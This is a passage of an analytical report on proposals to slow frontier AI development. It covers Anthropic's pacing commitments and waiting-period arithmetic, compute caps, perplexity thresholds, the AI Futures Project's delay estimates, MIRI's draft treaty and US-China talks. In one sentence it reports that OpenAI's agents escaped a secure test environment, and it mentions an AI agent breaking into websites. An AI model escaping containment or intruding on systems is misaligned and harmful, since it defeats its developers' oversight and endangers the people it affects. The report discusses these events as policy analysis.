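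The two companies differ over who should decide. OpenAI wants laboratories to share standards, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the company did not say where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Anthropic wants the limits set by law. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected to Anthropic's approach because Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had nothing to offer on aligning the officials who would control it.

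Sceptics doubted that Anthropic had given up much. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders never saw the original start date for pretraining and will not see the actual one. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, as a risk to investors, before presenting it in November as safety leadership. Claude Opus 5.5 had come out ten days after the first pacing essay, and two more models ten days before the company went public. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though some funds had to buy them because a stock index was adding the company that day. Even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

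OpenAI said its own pause in September also had a "real competitive cost". That pause seems to have been a reaction to an accident. According to a Fortune headline of 26 September, OpenAI was stopping training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

Amodei still calls a full halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Anthropic's June promise could be read as a yes, but Amodei's other two reasons for opposing a halt, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply even if China stopped too.

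### How each method slows a developer

Embedded evaluators can make a company's promises to slow down more believable, because they can check from the inside whether it keeps them, but they do not slow development themselves. For instance, an evaluator who could read Anthropic's records could confirm that nobody had used a new model for capability research during the 14 days, so rivals would not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

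A waiting period weakens the loop in which each model helps to build the next, but research continues because staff keep working with the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the new one 2 times as fast. In a 60-day wait they do 60 × 1.5 = 90 days' worth of work instead of 120. They make up the missing 30 in 15 days at the new speed, so the wait delays them by 15 days. In general, a wait of W days delays research by W(1 − a/b) days, where a is the old speed and b is the new one. If the new model makes staff four times as fast as the old one did, the same 60-day wait delays them by 45 days. The wait therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest, which is when Amodei wants it to work.

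Two gaps could weaken the promise to wait. Anthropic exempts safety and security work and decides for itself which research qualifies. The wait also applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a developer could make many small improvements that each fall short of that definition.

A compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use for AI research and development. Inspectors can count chips and hours without judging how dangerous a model is. The cap has to cover experiments as well as large training runs, or the company will run more experiments. It may also have to tighten over time, since better methods get more progress out of the same chips.

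Capability thresholds require a company to show that its safeguards are good enough before it trains or releases a model above a certain level. How long this holds the company up depends on the safeguards. If they are ready, the threshold causes no delay, and if nobody knows how to build them, it could cause an indefinite one. OpenAI proposes to define the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

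(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen between four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI has begun to publish its figures, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reports. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures.

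Lifland (2026) prefers compute caps to thresholds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over whether a given model is safe enough. He still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

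### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has used a model to estimate how long Anthropic's measures would delay two milestones, an AI that fully automates AI research and one that can do nearly all office work. The figures are medians.

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
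| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for office work |
| A 60-to-90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for office work |

The six-week delay gains so little time because researchers still run experiments and find better methods, which will benefit the large training run. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. Lifland thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. A 14-day wait, by contrast, applies again to each new model, so it gains several times as much time as a single delay three times as long. The wait has more effect on the office-work milestone than on the AI-research one, probably because the office-work milestone comes later and the lost time has longer to build up.

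Lifland's estimates for the waits are generous because he assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which goes further than Anthropic's wording. He also assumes that developers follow the rule throughout the period. If Anthropic alone waits, the frontier as a whole is delayed by less. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty around every median is wide.

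By these estimates, Amodei's proposals would gain much less time than the year or two he had hoped for. The longest wait he recommends would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. He might reply that an agency could lengthen the wait, and that the law he wants has other provisions. Lifland disagrees more fundamentally, because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would stop AI research and development now, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown.

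The estimates measure only when dangerous AI arrives, not how much safety work gets done before then, which also depends on how many people do it. If Anthropic really has moved more than a hundred people to safety and security, that could matter more than the two or three days its delay adds, particularly if they stay there after pretraining starts in January.

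## Asking the public and governments to stop or slow development

The delays that companies have offered would postpone dangerous AI by weeks or months, and antitrust law discourages companies from agreeing to longer ones. Anyone who thinks safety work needs many years must therefore look to governments, which can regulate every company at once, sign treaties and punish those who refuse.

### Why MIRI gave up on building

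MIRI's leaders gave up their first plan because they had lost hope that alignment research, including their own, would succeed in time. Then ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Officials and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Its leaders still thought a political solution was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan they knew of. One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at politics and would achieve more in the next few years by giving regulators and company leaders stronger technical evidence.

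MIRI (2024) said its new aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected ordinary bargaining to reduce any law to a useless compromise unless lawmakers understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore chose to be blunt. It wrote that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private but gave the public a watered-down version. Its smaller request was for an "off-switch", meaning the laws and technical controls that would let governments stop dangerous development later. The AI workers' petition of July 2026 asked for something similar.

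MIRI also planned a short book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods and understanding would cause human extinction, whoever made it.

Yudkowsky now campaigns for a worldwide ban, a reversal from 2008, when he expected one to fail if even a single group refused to take part. To prevent this, MIRI proposes that enough powerful countries unite to stop anyone who refuses.

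### The treaty MIRI proposes

Aaron Scher and three MIRI colleagues drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council, which other powers could join. The treaty would limit the number of basic arithmetical operations a training run could use.

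| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve the run and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban new models trained even at that scale. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

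Inspectors would check the limits mainly by monitoring computer chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. At first inspectors would need constant access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices might later do some of the monitoring.

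The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way around it, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. The limit above which training runs are banned is 100 times the limit above which they need approval. At the current rate of improvement, after about 4.2 years a run too small to need approval could produce a model that today would require a banned one. Sudden advances could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

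Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so the coalition could monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This monitoring becomes less effective as AI takes over the research. Scher and colleagues thought their draft would work if governments adopted it in 2025. They warned that once an AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive inspection. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the draft probably needs those extra controls already.

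Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country or company worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft borrows much of its structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty would have to stop every attempt to build one.

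The restrictions might last for decades. The coalition could lift them once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to sign, so they propose starting with small steps that build trust.

### Racing safely or refusing to race

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute invited the head of every American frontier company to sign, and none did. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

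Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, concluded that people worried about AI had split into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of competition, weak regulation or China, and wants its own company or country to build it first. Camp B thinks the race itself leads to loss of control, tyranny or extinction. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. He thought most politicians missed this distinction and saw only people for or against AI.

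The split over regulation has since narrowed. Amodei now wants Congress to require waiting periods and let the government block dangerous models, but he still opposes a halt. The remaining disagreement is whether developers should keep moving towards superintelligence before anybody knows how to make it safe.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls his framing counterproductive. Plan 1 is to seek international agreement to stop the race, and Plan 2 is to try to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People can work on one and still support the other. Plan 2 receives far more money, so an extra dollar might do more good in Plan 1, even if the donor expects Plan 1 to fail. The writer, who was pessimistic about alignment, feared that asking people to pick a side would push sincere safety researchers closer to colleagues who use safety as an excuse for racing.

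Others thought the conflict was real. One commenter on Tegmark's post wrote that if you believe a plan will kill everyone, you have to tell the people pursuing it to stop, even if they mean well. Another argued that people who have given up on stopping the race want to run faster in it. This is more true of companies than of researchers, because alignment research is useful whether or not governments stop the race, while a new frontier model puts pressure on every rival and makes a halt harder to arrange.

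A commenter who works at OpenAI refused to sign for other reasons. They wrote that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and that a ban would probably drive companies or countries to work in secret, which would be terrible for safety. Tegmark replied to the first point that experts could settle the wording once people had agreed that they wanted a ban. MIRI's inspectors are meant to address the danger of secrecy, which a statement of principle cannot do.

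### Three answers to the question of China

Amodei, the AI Futures Project and MIRI all want more time for safety work and accept that China limits how much time the United States can take alone, but they draw different conclusions.

| | Amodei | AI Futures Project | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Democracies slow down, but by no more than their lead | The United States pauses AI research as soon as possible | The United States and China lead a worldwide halt |
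| China's role | A partner in talks at the last stage, with limits on its access to chips | A partner in talks from the start of the pause | Joint leader of the coalition |
| If China refuses | Democracies stay ahead | American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing, and the United States tries to slow China down | The plan fails, because it needs both countries |

Amodei opposes a halt partly because he fears that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid, and that if they succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei does not explain which abilities the lead must cover, or how a small advantage on tests turns into military dominance. Drones also need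 minerals, factories and engineers. He adds that a huge American lead could itself be dangerous, because Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI before it was too late.

Bauschard also calls Amodei inconsistent for fearing that AI will escape control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. This criticism is weaker because Amodei names both dangers in the passage Bauschard quotes.

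The pause that Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want would use up the American lead during talks with China. If the lead is six months and the talks fail after four, American companies would have only two months left to be careful. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before agreeing on START, the 1991 treaty that cut their nuclear arsenals. A pause of a few months could therefore produce a first joint step, but is unlikely to produce a full treaty unless China also stopped during the talks.

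MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI therefore insists on a worldwide treaty, which is the hardest kind to get.

### How governments have responded

Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown, but said some "guardrails" were possible. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments also said halting AI was not an option. After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at one to two years, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, which is far longer than the measured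 lead of a few months. If Trump is right, American companies could, by Amodei's reasoning, slow down by a year or more. Trump instead wants to protect the lead by going faster.

China objected mainly to Amodei's wish to restrict its access to technology. Its Foreign Ministry called for cooperation over confrontation, and the state-backed newspaper Global Times saw a "Cold War" mentality, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. We cannot infer from these complaints how Beijing would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally.

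There are some signs that China is interested in global rules on AI. Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports that Xi proposed a global pact on AI governance at a summit of the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. MIRI has compiled Chinese statements since 2017 showing willingness to discuss such rules. But at the same summit Xi urged countries to encourage open-source technology, which would spread capable models more widely and make MIRI's treaty harder to enforce. Trump also said that China shared his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

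The American and Chinese governments did agree in September to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects it might be used to warn of an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on what counts as serious. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that current relations allow.

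The channel does not limit development, but if it leads both governments to require incident reports, they will learn more about what their companies are doing. They would also need that information for any treaty.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result he announced afterwards was an agreement that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips,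 including those it rents in other countries. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What outreach has achieved

Americans are uneasy about AI, but mostly for reasons other than extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters' overall opinion of AI was more negative than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In a 2025 poll for the Seismic Report, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance.

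Few people turn up to protest against superintelligence. In March 2026 between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, where Soares spoke. They wanted chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did. Anthropic made a similar conditional promise three months later, though the timing alone doesn't show that the protest influenced it. The industry's supporters have far more money. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by investors and AI executives, says it has raised $140 million to support the industry and has reported more than $75 million of it.

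Supporters of regulation have still won some victories. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, concluded in its *AI Safety Newsletter* that the November 2026 midterm elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Illinois followed California and New York by passing an AI safety bill, which the Future of Life Institute called the strongest in America. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reported that members of both parties in Congress called for action after the September warnings. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, discussed legislation on "catastrophic risks". But The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* described Congress as still divided and inactive.

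None of this amounts to support for a halt. A candidate can favour AI regulation because of jobs or child safety, and a law that makes developers publish safety plans still lets them build as fast as they like. An off-switch may appeal to more people than a halt. Trump endorsed an AI "kill switch" earlier in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter.

Campaigners disagree about which message to use and have little evidence to settle the question. MIRI admits that it is hard to measure how well its interviews, articles and podcasts work. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* thought donors deserved concrete reasons to choose MIRI over other organisations.

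Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants to join forces with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. He argues that Congress will write AI laws anyway and that whoever organises will shape them. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a broad movement would win laws on those subjects and drop existential risk. He would rather rely on the credibility of experts and the public's general sympathy for regulation. The polls suggest McCoy is right about how to attract supporters, but they also support Leicht's fear, since a movement that follows its members' priorities would put extinction last.

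Alarming messages also risk provoking violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the protest group PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's article argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect.

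### Objections to a halt

A commenter closer to Camp A called the book's plan politically naive, given that Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening Taiwan. The commenter would have taken Yudkowsky more seriously if he had proposed something like the limited nuclear deals with Russia and Iran. Scher and colleagues published their detailed draft a few weeks later, which answers the complaint that MIRI had no concrete plan. They still assume that leaders will agree to a halt once they understand the danger, an assumption the commenter doubted.

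Many people also object that a halt would favour whoever cheats. MIRI replies that a large project is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. An open breach is harder to deal with, because a country that kept its chips could abandon the treaty and restart quickly, leaving others little time to react. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, and they accept that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

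Cheating also becomes easier as chips spread and methods improve. MIRI cites this as a reason to act now, whereas some supporters of continued development would wait for a frightening demonstration to persuade governments. A demonstration might win more support, but by then governments would have more chips to find and more capable models to control.

The harm done by delaying AI depends heavily on how much good AI would do. Suppose a halt removes a 10% risk that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, which saves 800 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, a halt of about 13 years would lose as many lives as it saved. If it prevented a quarter of deaths, the halt would have to last about 53 years to do so. Both periods would be shorter if the risk were smaller or the halt removed only part of it, and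 enormously longer if future generations were counted. MIRI agrees that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, and its treaty would allow narrow medical and scientific AI in the meantime.

A treaty could also concentrate power. Governments would track chips, inspect data centres and watch researchers, and China and the United States would lead the council that ran the system. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but argue that the race is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, and as few as one to ten people might control it. This argument assumes that the superintelligence would be obedient, which they doubt. The surveillance would begin as soon as governments signed. As safeguards, Scher and colleagues suggest giving inspectors narrow powers, sharing control among several countries and making the system's work public, all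 of which China and the United States would have to accept for themselves.
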